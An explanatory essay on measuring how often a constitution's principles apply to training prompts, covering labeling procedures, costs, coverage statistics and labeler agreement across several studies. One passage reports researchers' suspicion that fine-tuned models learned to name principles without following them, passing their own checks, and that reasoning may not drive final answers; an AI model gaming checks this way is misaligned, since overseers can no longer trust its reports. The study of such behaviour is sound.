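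A developer can also use one call per item, giving the model the whole constitution and asking for a verdict on each principle. This is much cheaper, but the verdicts are no longer independent, and a model working through 75 principles may spend little reasoning on each. The order of the two responses can also affect its verdicts, so Clifford and colleagues swap the responses to reduce this effect.

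The permitted answers matter a great deal, whichever way the developer asks. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had models rate their own drafts from 1 to 5 on every principle in a constitution, with no option for "does not apply", and rewrite a draft if any rating fell below 3. The researchers chose unusual principles that the models had not been trained on. One required the model to work major events from US history into its responses.

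In one conversation, a parent asked how to get a child to do chores. Mistral-7B gave its draft answer a 1 on US history, a 3 on supporting local businesses, and a 5 on geopolitical neutrality, although geopolitical neutrality is no more relevant to chores than US history is. Because of the 1, the model rewrote the answer to suggest teaching responsibility with examples from the Great Depression and the Underground Railroad.

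The 1 is defensible because the history principle, read literally, applies to every response. But ratings like these can't be converted into relevance labels, because a response gets the highest rating on a prohibition that never came up and can get the lowest on an instruction that doesn't suit the conversation. In another conversation, about taking lecture notes, a Claude model gave its draft a 3 on US history for mentioning the Industrial Revolution in passing.

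In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, the follow-up to that paper, Bell and colleagues replaced numerical ratings with a written explanation because the ratings were inefficient and hard to calibrate. The model writes a short paragraph explaining which principles are "violated, weakly upheld, or irrelevant" and which leave room for improvement, then decides whether to keep or revise the draft. The change also lets the model mark a principle as not applicable.

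The model doesn't have to label any principle irrelevant, however. Bell and colleagues print two worked examples, and the model mentions three principles in one and two in the other, calling none of them irrelevant. Their training constitutions had 8 to 15 principles, so most went unmentioned. An unmentioned principle could be irrelevant, already satisfied or simply overlooked. A developer who wants labels should require the model to judge every principle, with "irrelevant" as one of the choices.

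Long lists of principles may also cause problems. Bell and colleagues tested their models on legal questions under a constitution of 53 principles and under a subset of 12. A judge model compared each trained model with its untrained version. One trained model won 49 percent of the comparisons under the full list and only 16 percent under the short one. The models wrote new responses for each list, so the judge may not have caused the difference. But the researchers doubted the judge enough to leave the legal results out of their main findings. For relevance labels, an obvious precaution is to label a few hundred prompts with both the full list and a shorter one, then compare the rates.

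### What 750,000 judgments cost

The same paper's token counts allow a rough estimate of the length of a labeling call. Going from 12 legal principles to 53 added 1,237 tokens to one model's input, or about 30 per principle. The prompts took about 60 tokens each, and responses from the untrained models averaged 238. If the instructions to the labeler take another 110, a call with one principle and one prompt is about 200 tokens, and adding a pair of responses brings it to about 680.

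| Procedure | Calls | Input tokens, prompts only | Input tokens, with response pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One principle per call | 750,000 | 150 million | 510 million |
| One per call, best 10 principles after a filter | 100,000 | 20 million | 68 million |
| All 75 principles in one call | 10,000 | 24 million | 29 million |
| Best 10 principles in one call, after a filter | 10,000 | 5 million | 10 million |

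Putting the whole list in one call saves more when the items are long, because the model reads each response pair once instead of 75 times. The model also has to write 75 verdicts, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. Many systems can store and reuse input that repeats across calls, which reduces the savings somewhat.

The filter in the table is the embedding comparison. It keeps the 10 principles most similar to each prompt and discards the other 65, so the language model makes 87 percent fewer judgments. The Rule Adapter similarly filters rules for response pairs. It reduces the number of ratings Li and colleagues need for each new pair from 200, one for each of 100 rules and two responses, to 10.

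Any principle the filter discards for a prompt counts as irrelevant to that prompt. The filter will discard principles about manner, such as one against flattery, for almost every prompt, so their measured rates would be close to zero. Exempting these principles from the filter avoids this. If 15 of the 75 principles are exempt, they add at most 150,000 calls, and the total is still a third of the original.

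A developer can also check the discards directly by running the language model on a sample of them. Sampling one percent of the 650,000 discarded combinations takes 6,500 calls. If the model finds 65 of those relevant, the filter has probably discarded about 6,500 relevant combinations in total. If the model also found 30,000 relevant combinations among the 100,000 that the filter kept, then the filter missed about 18 percent of the relevant ones. The misses are worth breaking down by principle, because the filter could miss 18 percent overall but nearly all the relevant combinations for a few principles.

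### Principles cited in written reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it judges or revises, it often names the principles it is using, and counting those names gives another kind of label. Giving every principle a short tag, as Bell and colleagues do with "Ask for clarification" and "Friendly", lets a simple text search find the citations. The search takes almost no compute if the reasoning already exists, but generating the reasoning takes a lot. Their trained models wrote an average of 1,424 tokens per prompt, six times as many as the untrained ones, so 10,000 prompts would take about 14 million output tokens.

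Citations come closer than the other labels to showing which principles decided a comparison, but they leave a lot out. During training, Bell and colleagues told the judge to explain its verdict in one sentence if possible, which leaves room for only a principle or two. Models also sometimes mention a principle without relying on it, so when the researchers classified refusals, they sensibly counted a principle only if the response used it as its reason.

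Training can change how often a model cites principles even when their relevance stays the same. With prompting alone, one model in the study flagged 21 percent of its drafts for revision. After training, it flagged all of them. It presumably also described principles as weakly upheld far more often, although the prompts had not changed. In the earlier *Reflect* paper, Bell and colleagues suspected that models they had fine-tuned on revised answers might have learned to mention principles by name without following them, and so passed their own checks.

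A citation also doesn't prove that the principle had any influence. Bell and colleagues caution that some final responses may not follow from the reasoning before them, and that their results can't rule this out.

### Labels that come with synthetic prompts

If a developer has a model write a prompt for a particular principle, that principle is the prompt's label. Li and colleagues had an uncensored model write 500 prompts this way, each from a template filled in with one safety rule and a level of harm. An easy test of the selection formula would be to check whether that rule was later among the five selected for the responses.

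*HaloGuard 1.0* labels prompts the same way on a much larger scale, though its constitution defines which requests the model should block and isn't meant for AI feedback training. The constitution has 46 policies, 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, a model wrote harmful prompts and harmless counterparts with the same topic and similar wording. The dataset has 1,259,451 prompts in 46 languages besides English.

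Labels made this way record what the developer asked for, which may differ from what the writing model produced. The HaloGuard developers had a judge model compare prompts with their specifications and rewrite any that didn't match. The judge skipped batches containing encoded text, which it couldn't read. When prompts for one policy repeatedly failed to match, the developers took this as a sign that the policy or the instructions for generating its prompts were badly written.

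Another weakness is that each training prompt carries only one main label. A request for help in tricking a pensioner out of bank details concerns both fraud and privacy, but its label records only the one the developer had in mind. Construction labels therefore underestimate activation rates. The underestimate is largest for broad principles such as honesty, which is relevant to thousands of prompts that developers wrote to test something else.

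The HaloGuard developers also distinguish between what their constitution covers and what their data contain. The 2,940 subcategories describe the planned coverage. Sampling, deduplication and translation later changed the proportions. The target for the English version was 30 percent harmful prompts, 40 percent harmless prompts close to a harmful topic, and 30 percent ordinary harmless prompts. In the multilingual dataset, the shares are 35, 48 and 17 percent. The share of ordinary prompts probably fell because the developers translated only the harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts.

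The same can happen to a single principle. Suppose a developer orders 10,000 prompts, split equally among 75 principles, so accessibility gets 133. If most of those are requests for help with a screen reader in nearly the same words, removing duplicates might leave 40. Accessibility's planned share is still 1.3 percent, but in a final set of 8,000 prompts its rate by construction label is 0.5 percent. To notice this, the developer has to keep each prompt's label until the last step. The final files in the HaloGuard release don't record which prompts had been disguised with an attack pattern or an encoding, so the developers could count those only in the source data.

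## What have audits of training data found?

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) sorted 6,501 items from Anthropic's human preference data into seven values and placed only 3 percent under justice and rights. These values are much broader than the principles of a constitution. But the dataset includes red-team conversations like those Anthropic used for constitutional training, so the audit gives a rough idea of what such prompts rarely cover.

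### Seven values in Anthropic's preference data

Obi and colleagues built their list of values by searching nine databases of philosophy and science-studies journals for the phrase "human value", noting the main value each paper discussed, and grouping related values. Five researchers practiced on the data and then each labeled the same 200 items. Their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, which works like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two labelers, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning chance agreement. The figure is high, but the five had already discussed the categories over several rounds, and people working only from written definitions might agree less.

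After labeling the full sample, the researchers trained a classifier on 80 percent of the items and tested it on the rest. The classifier was based on RoBERTa, a small language model that developers often adapt for sorting text. The table gives its F1 score for each value. F1 combines how often the classifier is correct when it assigns a value with the share of items with that value that it finds. A perfect score is 1.

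| Value | Hand-labeled items | Share of sample | Classifier F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information seeking | 2,403 | 36.96% | 0.831 |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 1,999 | 30.75% | 0.815 |
| Duty and accountability | 619 | 9.52% | 0.813 |
| Civility and tolerance | 495 | 7.61% | 0.808 |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 396 | 6.09% | 0.629 |
| Well-being and peace | 386 | 5.94% | 0.649 |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 203 | 3.12% | 0.883 |

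The low scores for empathy and well-being probably have more to do with overlap between categories than with a shortage of examples, which is the explanation Obi and colleagues give. A shortage can't be the whole reason, because justice and rights has the fewest examples and the highest score. The researchers labeled a question about the fastest way to lose ten pounds as well-being and a question about where to get a flu shot as information seeking, but someone else could reasonably swap those labels. A request for help buying a slave, which they labeled as justice and rights, is much easier to classify.

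The researchers then ran the classifier on three complete datasets. Anthropic's dataset contains each conversation twice, once with the answer people preferred and once with the answer they rejected. Alpaca GPT-4 pairs instructions with answers by GPT-4. WebGPT Comparisons contains questions that an OpenAI model answered using web searches.

| Dataset | Items | Wisdom and knowledge | Information seeking | Justice and rights |
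| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, preferred answers | 169,352 | 33.84% | 31.71% | 1.76% |
| Anthropic, rejected answers | 169,352 | 33.71% | 31.82% | 1.76% |
| Alpaca GPT-4 | 52,002 | 66.56% | 26.45% | 0.17% |
| WebGPT Comparisons | 19,578 | 78.17% | 5.67% | 0.04% |

The last figure in the table amounts to about 8 items out of nearly 20,000. People reviewed 500 of the classifier's outputs and found 84 percent correct. That is reassuring for the common values but provides little evidence about the rare ones, since a random 500 would include only about seven items that the classifier had labeled as justice and rights.

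The two estimates for Anthropic's data also don't match. Justice and rights made up 3.12 percent of the hand-labeled sample but 1.76 percent of the full dataset. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a random sample of that size should usually come within about 0.3 points of the true figure. The classifier's measured errors can't explain the gap either. Its measured F1 score was above 0.72, the highest score possible if it were finding only 56 percent as many items as it should. Either the hand-labeled sample had unusually many of these items, or the classifier does worse on the full dataset than on the test set, which would have contained only about 40 of them.

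The preferred and rejected answers have almost identical profiles, probably because the classifier read only the first 128 tokens of each item, or roughly 100 words. The two versions of a conversation are the same up to the final answer, so in longer conversations the classifier never reached the part that differed.

Even with a longer limit, the labels mostly describe a conversation's topic. In one example, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the preferred answer suggests a mocking new name for them. Obi and colleagues labeled this example as civility and tolerance, but noted that training a model on the answer could do harm. *Value Imprint* therefore measures something close to the topic rate, and a high share for civility wouldn't show that people preferred the more civil answers.

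About two thirds of the hand-labeled sample falls under the two largest categories, "information seeking" and "wisdom and knowledge." Both are odd values to look for in an answer. Information seeking describes what the user wants, so the audit's results largely show that people ask chatbots questions.

### What a single label hides

*Value Imprint* gives each item exactly one label. In one conversation, a user insists that a dog is property, like a PlayStation, and can't see why hitting it is wrong. The model explains that hurting dogs is illegal and that there are other reasons not to do it. The researchers labeled this conversation "justice and animal rights", but "duty and accountability", which includes obeying the law, would fit as well, and the user is clearly also looking for an explanation.

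Because each item has only one label, the 3.12 percent for justice and rights is the share of items in which it was chosen over the other six values. The share to which it was relevant could be much higher. Values that tend to accompany a practical request are probably undercounted the most. For example, a person who wants a flu shot cares about their health, but the label records only that they wanted information.

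An audit of a constitution should therefore let labelers mark as many principles as apply, or none.

### Principles that apply to almost nothing

Before refinement, the model-written principles that Clifford and colleagues tested covered about 14 percent of comparisons on average, but a few broad principles raised that average. The median principle covered less than 5 percent of the training comparisons in 11 of the 18 combinations of dataset and model, and more than 8 percent in only two.

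The lowest median relevance was 0.4 percent, for principles that DeepSeek v3.1 proposed from 520 comparisons in AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. Half of those principles applied to about two comparisons or fewer. Their median accuracy was 100 percent, which is easy to reach on so few comparisons.

Some of the narrow principles are very specific. PRISM is a collection of conversations with people of diverse backgrounds, and the principles GPT-4o mini proposed from it include ones that favor answers with practical cashflow advice, more detailed cleaning steps, or no mention of the user's earlier recipe failures. A model wrote each principle from a few comparisons, so it isn't surprising that many apply to few others. The selection method may have made this worse. The researchers chose the 30 principles that together best reproduced the human choices by majority vote,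 and a narrow principle can be chosen for correcting one or two mistakes.

After filtering and rewriting, median coverage ranged from 6.2 to 83.8 percent. Part of this increase was guaranteed because the procedure removed any principle with coverage below 2 or 4 percent, depending on the run.

The list of principles also depends on the model that writes it. DeepSeek's principles for PRISM focused more on relationships and understanding the user's concerns than GPT-4o mini's did, but a judge using either list matched about 66 percent of the human choices in new comparisons. Two audits of the same data could therefore produce different lists of values that predict people's choices equally well. Clifford and colleagues mention an alternative by Movva and colleagues, *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025). It uses sparse autoencoders, which are neural networks that break a model's representation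 of a text into recurring features.

Findeis and colleagues chose most of the traits on their list by hand, partly because those traits had worked well in earlier experiments. The list therefore probably contains fewer traits that rarely apply.

Their results also show the direction of people's preferences, which coverage does not measure. In the Chatbot Arena data, people tended to choose answers with more confident statements (strength 0.10) and reject answers that admitted more limitations or uncertainty (−0.05). Strength combines how often a trait separates the answers with how consistently people favor it. A principle about humility could have high coverage in such data even though most of the human labels went against it.

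The same comparisons can also reward a trait more or less strongly depending on who judges them. In the MultiPref dataset, greater length had a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert judgments, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert judgments, and 0.38 in GPT-4 Turbo's judgments. All five sets covered the same answers, which therefore differed in length equally often, so the higher strengths mean that the non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo favored the longer answer more consistently than the experts did.

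### Citations in 51 million comments

Far larger sets of labels already exist. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on web documents, some with short comments inserted. The comments are in the voice of an assistant that holds the values in a 35-article constitution. A model wrote them for 51.4 million documents and cited relevant articles by number, such as 2.1 for physical safety. Anyone with the data could count how often each article is cited by searching for its number.

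Minder and colleagues don't give those counts. They mention only that the comments very rarely cite article 6.2, which covers democratic norms and oversight. This may be partly because of the instructions to the model that wrote the comments, which list common topics and the articles to cite for them, such as 2.3 for slurs and 5.3 for self-harm. The list names eight articles, but not 6.2. An auditor who gives a labeler examples for only some principles can expect the same kind of imbalance.

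Raw counts would also be misleading because of how the researchers chose the documents. They selected every document that a safety classifier rated as harmful, plus an equal amount of harmless text. Only about 5 percent of the original documents had a harmful rating. Suppose the comments cite some article in 20 percent of the harmful documents and 1 percent of the harmless ones. If the two groups have the same number of documents, the article's rate among the comments is 10.5 percent. Its rate in the original collection is much lower:

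$$0.05 \times 20\% + 0.95 \times 1\% = 1.95\%$$

Any prompt set with extra prompts of one kind needs the same correction before it can be used to estimate how often a principle comes up in ordinary use. The uncorrected rate is the right one for describing what a model trained on.

The project's fine-tuning data is more useful for auditing prompts than the web documents are. It has 300,000 conversations, 90 percent with general prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and 10 percent with safety prompts. The responses cite articles in the same way. The project's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, lists both the comments and the fine-tuning data. Counting the citations would give a citation rate for each article, although an article can be relevant to a prompt even if the response doesn't cite it.

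The researchers also used a model to write multiple-choice questions for each of the 35 articles. The model's safety filter blocked the questions on dangerous capabilities, so the researchers wrote eight of them by hand. A developer who uses a model to generate training prompts for each principle could easily end up missing prompts on dangerous capabilities too.

None of these studies counts how often each clause of a publicly written constitution applies to the prompts used in its training. Such a count takes only simple arithmetic once the prompts are labeled, and it could have helped Anthropic's team spot problems with its shared prompt set in 2023.

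### How to read a coverage histogram

In an invented example, labelers mark which of a constitution's eight principles are relevant to each of 1,000 prompts. A prompt can have several labels, and there are 1,155 labels in all.

| Principle | Prompts | Activation rate | Share of all labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Be honest | 600 | 60% | 51.9% |
| Do not help with unlawful acts | 300 | 30% | 26.0% |
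| Do not insult groups of people | 150 | 15% | 13.0% |
| Protect private information | 60 | 6% | 5.2% |
| Be careful with medical advice | 30 | 3% | 2.6% |
| Suit the answer to children | 12 | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Be accessible to disabled people | 3 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Consider animal welfare | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A coverage histogram shows each principle's activation rate as a bar. Sorting the bars from highest to lowest makes rare principles easier to find than keeping them in the constitution's order. When comparing two prompt sets, using the first set's order for both charts makes it easier to see which principles gained or lost coverage.

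On an ordinary scale, the rare principles almost disappear. If the bar for honesty is 10 centimeters tall, the bar for accessibility is half a millimeter. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the rate by ten, they are a little over two steps apart. Dots work better than bars on such a scale, because a bar's length depends on where the axis starts. A rate of zero can't be plotted on this scale, so software may drop animal welfare from the chart without warning. The auditor should list it separately, since it is the principle with the biggest problem.

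The chart also leaves out prompts with no relevant principle. If there are 140 of them here, 14 percent of the prompts don't help train the model on any of the eight principles.

The average activation rate is 14.4 percent, but the median is 4.5 percent, so the average is a poor guide to whether most principles have enough prompts. Clifford and colleagues' unrefined principles had a similar gap between the average and the typical principle.

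An auditor can set a minimum rate and report the share of principles that fall below it. Two of the eight principles fall below a minimum of 1 percent, and four fall below 5 percent. Rates alone can mislead, because 0.3 percent is 3 prompts in this set but 300 in a set of 100,000. It is safer to state the minimum as a number of prompts as well.

### The effective number of principles

A single figure can also describe how evenly the labels are spread. Let $q_p$ be principle $p$'s share of all labels, as in the last column of the table. The entropy of these shares, and the effective number of principles that follows from it, are

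$$H = -\sum_p q_p \ln q_p \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = e^{H}$$

with principles that have no labels adding nothing to the sum. If all eight principles had equal shares, the effective number would be 8. If one principle had every label, it would be 1. Here $H$ is 1.27 and the effective number is 3.5, so the labels are about as concentrated as if they were split evenly among three or four principles. The same calculation on *Value Imprint*'s hand-labeled sample gives 4.9 out of 7.

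The effective number is useful for comparing two versions of a prompt set, but it is a bad target because a developer could raise it by deleting useful prompts. Increasing the number of prompts relevant to accessibility from 3 to 30 would be a large improvement for that principle, but it would raise the effective number only from 3.5 to 3.8. Halving the number of prompts relevant to honesty would raise it to 4.2, even though no principle would gain any prompts.

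### Principles that activate together

Each activation rate covers only one principle. To find out which principles tend to be relevant to the same prompts, an auditor takes each pair of principles and counts the prompts where both are relevant. The table shows these counts for the four most common principles in the example. The diagonal repeats each principle's own count.

| | Honesty | Unlawful acts | Insults | Privacy |
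| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty | 600 | 120 | 30 | 30 |
| Unlawful acts | 120 | 300 | 45 | 48 |
| Insults | 30 | 45 | 150 | 6 |
| Privacy | 30 | 48 | 6 | 60 |

Common principles will often coincide by chance, so the useful comparison is with the number of shared prompts expected if the two were unrelated. With $n_a$ and $n_b$ as the two counts and $N$ as the number of prompts, the ratio of actual to expected overlap is

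$$\text{lift}(a,b) = \frac{n_{ab}\,N}{n_a\,n_b}$$

For insults and unlawful acts, the expected and actual overlaps are both 45 prompts, a lift of 1. For privacy and unlawful acts, the expected overlap is 18 prompts and the actual overlap is 48, a lift of about 2.7.

Of the privacy prompts, 80 percent also involve something unlawful, such as getting into another person's account. Only 12 raise privacy without any crime. A model could do well on most of the privacy prompts by refusing to help with crimes, and it would learn little about what to do when a user wants to tell a coworker about a friend's diagnosis. The 6 percent activation rate doesn't show this overlap, and adding more prompts about hacked accounts would raise the rate without teaching the model how to handle privacy when no crime is involved.

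The table also shows how much a principle's rate could fall if labelers had to choose only one principle per prompt. If they always chose unlawful acts over privacy when both applied, the rate for privacy would fall from 6 percent to at most 1.2 percent.

Lift is unreliable for rare principles. If two of the three accessibility prompts also ask for medical advice, the lift is about 22, the highest in the example, but it is based on only two prompts. An auditor who sorts pairs by lift will find many such cases at the top, so the counts should always appear next to the lift values.

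## Do labelers agree on which principles are relevant?

Clifford and colleagues had six language models apply the same principles to the same response pairs. On average, two models agreed 82.8 percent of the time on whether a principle applied. If a principle rarely applies, two labelers can agree this often while flagging almost entirely different response pairs, because they also agree on every pair that neither flags.

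### Six models read the same principles

The researchers took 10 of the principles that each model had proposed through inverse constitutional AI, 60 in all, and had every model vote on them for response pairs from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Coverage agreement is how often two models agree on whether a principle applies. Vote agreement is how often two models favor the same response when both mark the principle as applicable. The table gives both as percentages, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

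| Comparison | Coverage agreement | Vote agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model, repeated runs | 87.0 ± 2.1 | 80.5 ± 3.2 |
| Two different models | 82.8 ± 1.1 | 72.2 ± 2.0 |
| Two different models, refined principles | 80.9 ± 1.1 | 73.0 ± 2.1 |

In the first row, a model judged twice whether a principle applied, and its two verdicts differed in 13 percent of cases. This is surprising because the researchers had set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0.

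The gap between the first two rows helps separate noise from real differences in reading. Suppose one model flags a given pair with probability $p$ and another with probability $q$. If the runs are independent, the probability that the two models disagree is

$$p(1-q)+q(1-p) = \frac{2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)}{2} + (p-q)^2$$

The first term on the right is the average rate at which each model disagrees with itself. The second is zero unless the models tend to read the principle differently. In this experiment, the total is 17.2 percent and the first term is about 13.0, which leaves 4.2 points for differences in how the models read the principle. Self-disagreement therefore accounts for about three quarters of the disagreement between models. For votes, the same subtraction leaves 8.3 points out of 27.8.

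Clifford and colleagues stress that a substantial portion of the disagreement reflects genuine differences in interpretation. These differences do seem real, although the confidence intervals for coverage allow anything from about 2 to 6.5 points. A value of 4.2 could mean that two models consistently disagree on 4 percent of the items, or that one flags about 17 percent of them with probability 0.75 and the other flags those same items with probability 0.25.

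Running the labeler several times lets a developer average out noise, but it won't correct a model that misreads a principle every time. The rule for combining the votes also matters. Findeis and colleagues tried counting a trait as relevant only if several votes from a Gemini model all picked the same response. Average agreement with human labelers on relevance stayed at 80 percent, but for the trait "is more concise" it fell from 59 to 42 percent. A unanimity rule counts every contested case as "not relevant", so it changes the activation rate as well as the noise.

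### Why 83 percent can be close to chance

Suppose two labelers each flag 100 of 1,000 response pairs as relevant to some principle. If they flag at random, they will both flag about 10 pairs and both leave about 810 alone, so they will agree 82 percent of the time:

$$p_e = 0.1^2 + 0.9^2 = 0.82$$

If their observed agreement is 83 percent, Cohen's kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.83-0.82}{1-0.82} \approx 0.06$$

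At that level the two labelers share only 15 of their 100 flags. The other 85 flags from each are on pairs that the other labeler left alone. Both would report an activation rate of exactly 10 percent, and nothing in their coverage histograms would show that they had flagged different pairs. (The 10 percent is an illustration. The coverage of the principles in Clifford and colleagues' study varied widely.)

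Two labelers who each flag 10 percent of the pairs will agree on at least 80 percent of them, even if they never flag the same pair. A broken labeler that flags nothing would agree with each of them on 90 percent of the pairs, which is more often than they agree with each other.

This happens with people too. In *Feedback Forensics*, two of the researchers labeled 101 comparisons for ten traits without seeing the model's labels. The table shows how well they agreed on whether a trait was relevant.

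| Trait | Agreement on relevance | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses to answer the question | 98% | 0.74 |
| Is more factually correct | 90% | 0.61 |
| Ends with a follow-up question | 90% | 0.25 |
| Is more polite | 78% | 0.09 |
| Average of all ten traits | 82% | 0.34 |

Factual correctness and follow-up questions have the same raw agreement but very different kappas. When both researchers thought a trait was relevant, they picked the same response 88 percent of the time. The average kappa for these choices was 0.60 across the traits where it could be calculated. Findeis and colleagues conclude that it is harder to judge consistently whether a trait applies than which response shows more of it.

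Clifford and colleagues' models agreed more on coverage than on votes, but these raw figures don't correct for chance agreement. Two models voting at random between two responses would agree half the time, so the 72.2 percent agreement on votes is a kappa of about 0.44. Chance agreement on coverage is much higher than half when most principles rarely apply.

These results are also far below the 0.85 that Obi and colleagues' practiced labelers reached in *Value Imprint*.

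### Which agreement figure to report

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa because kappa can also mislead. When nearly every label is the same, kappa can be low or unstable even if the judges often agree. This concern is reasonable when only a few items are flagged, since changing two or three of those labels can change kappa a lot.

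Whether leaving out the same label should count as agreement depends on the task. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) gives two examples. People may disagree about whether an ambiguous drawing shows a rabbit or a duck, but they will all agree that it contains no other animals. Adding more animals to the list of labels therefore raises agreement without making anyone more reliable. Aircraft engineers with a checklist of defects also leave most boxes empty, but an empty box means that an engineer checked for that defect, so shared empty boxes should count.

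Labeling a constitution could resemble either case. If the labeler considers each principle separately, leaving one unflagged is a judgment that it isn't relevant. But when one call covers 75 principles, the model may never have considered most of them, so agreement on those is very weak evidence that they are irrelevant.

Some researchers replace kappa with a coefficient that stays higher for rare labels, such as Gwet's AC1. In the example with 100 flags each, AC1 is 0.79. Menzner and Leidner simulated annotators who ignored the items and flagged 20 percent of them at random. A kappa-like score was about zero, as it should be, but AC1 averaged 0.53. Menzner and Leidner treat the two scores as measuring different things, and advise choosing one before seeing the results. AC1 seems a poor choice for rare principles because it can give a decent score to labelers who are guessing.

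A different problem with a single kappa for the whole constitution is that it could be high even if labelers disagreed completely about every rare principle. In the version that Menzner and Leidner analyze, each label's weight is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often labelers assign it, so a principle flagged on 1 percent of prompts gets about one twenty-fifth of the weight of one flagged on half of them.

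They recommend reporting results label by label, including positive agreement, which for two labelers is

$$\text{positive agreement} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared flags}}{\text{flags by A} + \text{flags by B}}$$

In the example this is 30 out of 200, or 15 percent. The equivalent figure for unflagged pairs is 91 percent. These two figures and the flagging rate are much more informative than the 83 percent figure.

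### Did refinement make principles harder to apply?

Coverage agreement fell from 82.8 to 80.9 percent after Clifford and colleagues filtered and rewrote the principles. The researchers suggest that the new principles are less ambiguous but more complex, and they attribute most of the drop to GPT-5.4 nano, the weakest of the six models. A weak model could easily miss the exceptions in many of the new principles, such as "except when the prompt requests brevity" in a principle about preferring concrete details.

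But refined principles also apply much more often, which lowers chance agreement. On test data, the principles selected for the constitutions applied to about 17 percent of pairs on average before refinement and 50 percent after. If every principle applied at the average rate, chance agreement would be about 72 percent for the original principles and 50 percent for the refined ones, and kappa would rise from roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

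That calculation underestimates chance agreement for both sets, because coverage varied so much between principles. Two labelers will almost always agree by chance on a principle that applies to almost no prompts. Including the published spread of coverage as well as the averages raises the estimate of chance agreement to about 83 percent for the original principles and 72 percent for the refined ones. On that estimate, the models' agreement was no higher than chance for the original principles and about 9 percentage points above chance for the refined ones.

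Both estimates only approximate the study's actual kappa, because the agreement experiment used a smaller sample of principles whose coverage could differ, but they point in the same direction. The small drop in raw agreement is not good evidence that refinement made principles harder to apply.

### Longer definitions for harm categories

A more ambitious remedy is to write down exactly what counts. Berlin and Swanda (2026) tried this at Cisco, which sells AI security products. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, they replaced one-paragraph definitions of harassment, hate speech and nonviolent crime with long documents containing required elements, exclusions, worked examples and rulings on edge cases. The harassment document is over 300 lines long and allows labelers to flag a conversation only if it has all three required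 elements: a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behavior.

Six models labeled WildChat conversations using both short and long definitions. The largest improvement was for harassing intent, where GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 22.9 conversations per 1,000 with the short definition and 0.4 with the long one, a 57-fold reduction. Most other improvements were much smaller. For hateful content, disagreement between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus fell from 2.5 to 1.7 conversations per 1,000.

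Because harassment is rare, the 57-fold figure depends heavily on how the researchers weighted their sample. For each category, they sampled 200 suspected cases and 1,000 probably harmless conversations, then weighted the results to match real traffic, in which 0.88 percent of conversations were suspected harassment. One disagreement among the suspected cases therefore adds 0.044 per 1,000 to the disagreement rate, while one among the probably harmless conversations adds almost 1. A rate of 0.4 per 1,000 means about nine disagreements among the 200 suspected cases and none among the other 1,000.

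The long definition therefore mostly stopped the models from flagging ordinary conversations, such as ones with fictional targets or insults aimed at the AI. This would help a lot in measuring a small activation rate. But nine disagreements in 200 suspected cases still matter, especially as Berlin and Swanda note that some of their results rest on as few as 16 positive cases. A narrower definition also reduces disagreement by producing fewer flags, so we can't tell from raw counts how much of the drop is due to clearer wording.

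They interpreted disagreement between models mainly as a sign of gaps in a definition. But they ran each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much of the disagreement was noise. In Clifford and colleagues' experiment, most of the disagreement was noise.

### Three people against three models

Berlin and Swanda also compared three human annotators with three models. Both groups read the same long definitions and labeled 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The table shows how often each group's labels for the user's intent were not unanimous, per 1,000 conversations.

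| Category | Three humans | Three models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonviolent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

In actual conversations, the differences are 118 against 33 for nonviolent crime, 17 against 15 for harassment and 9 against 5 for hate speech. Only the first is large, and most of it may come from a single misunderstanding about piracy, which a short briefing might have prevented. One listed disagreement is a request to download a copyrighted movie for free, with a note that there were 100 similar cases. The definition explicitly covers piracy, but three of the four labelers didn't flag the request. If the fourth was one of the three in this comparison, those cases would make up most of the 118.

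The annotators also tended to choose only one category for a conversation, although several could apply. Labelers would probably do the same with a constitution. Someone who has just marked a prompt as relevant to privacy may not check whether it is also relevant to honesty. The models judged each category in a separate call, and human labelers could likewise judge one principle at a time.

### Would this work for broad principles?

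Berlin and Swanda didn't test principles like "be honest", which they would call behavioral principles rather than specifications for classifying text. They think long definitions may help more for categories with contested boundaries than for those with clear boundaries, but they leave the question open.

Models often disagree about whether an answer complies with some broad principles. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, reworded 56 principles from an earlier Claude constitution as rules and had five models judge whether real chatbot answers complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, on recognizing universal equality and on desiring only humanity's benefit, that happened in more than 85 percent of conversations.

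Counting a conversation as a disagreement when even one of the five models dissents is a strict test. If each model independently gives the less common verdict 13 percent of the time, all five will agree on only half of the conversations, although any two of them will agree 77 percent of the time. By the same calculation, two models would agree about 56 percent of the time on the two rules with the most disagreement, barely more than the 50 percent expected from coin flips.

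These were judgments of compliance, but much of the disagreement may arise because the rule isn't relevant to the prompt. For example, the rule to recognize universal equality clearly doesn't apply when a user asks for help with a spreadsheet formula, and a correct answer won't mention equality. If models have to judge compliance anyway, one might count the omission as a violation, while another might count the answer as compliant because nothing in it contradicts the rule.

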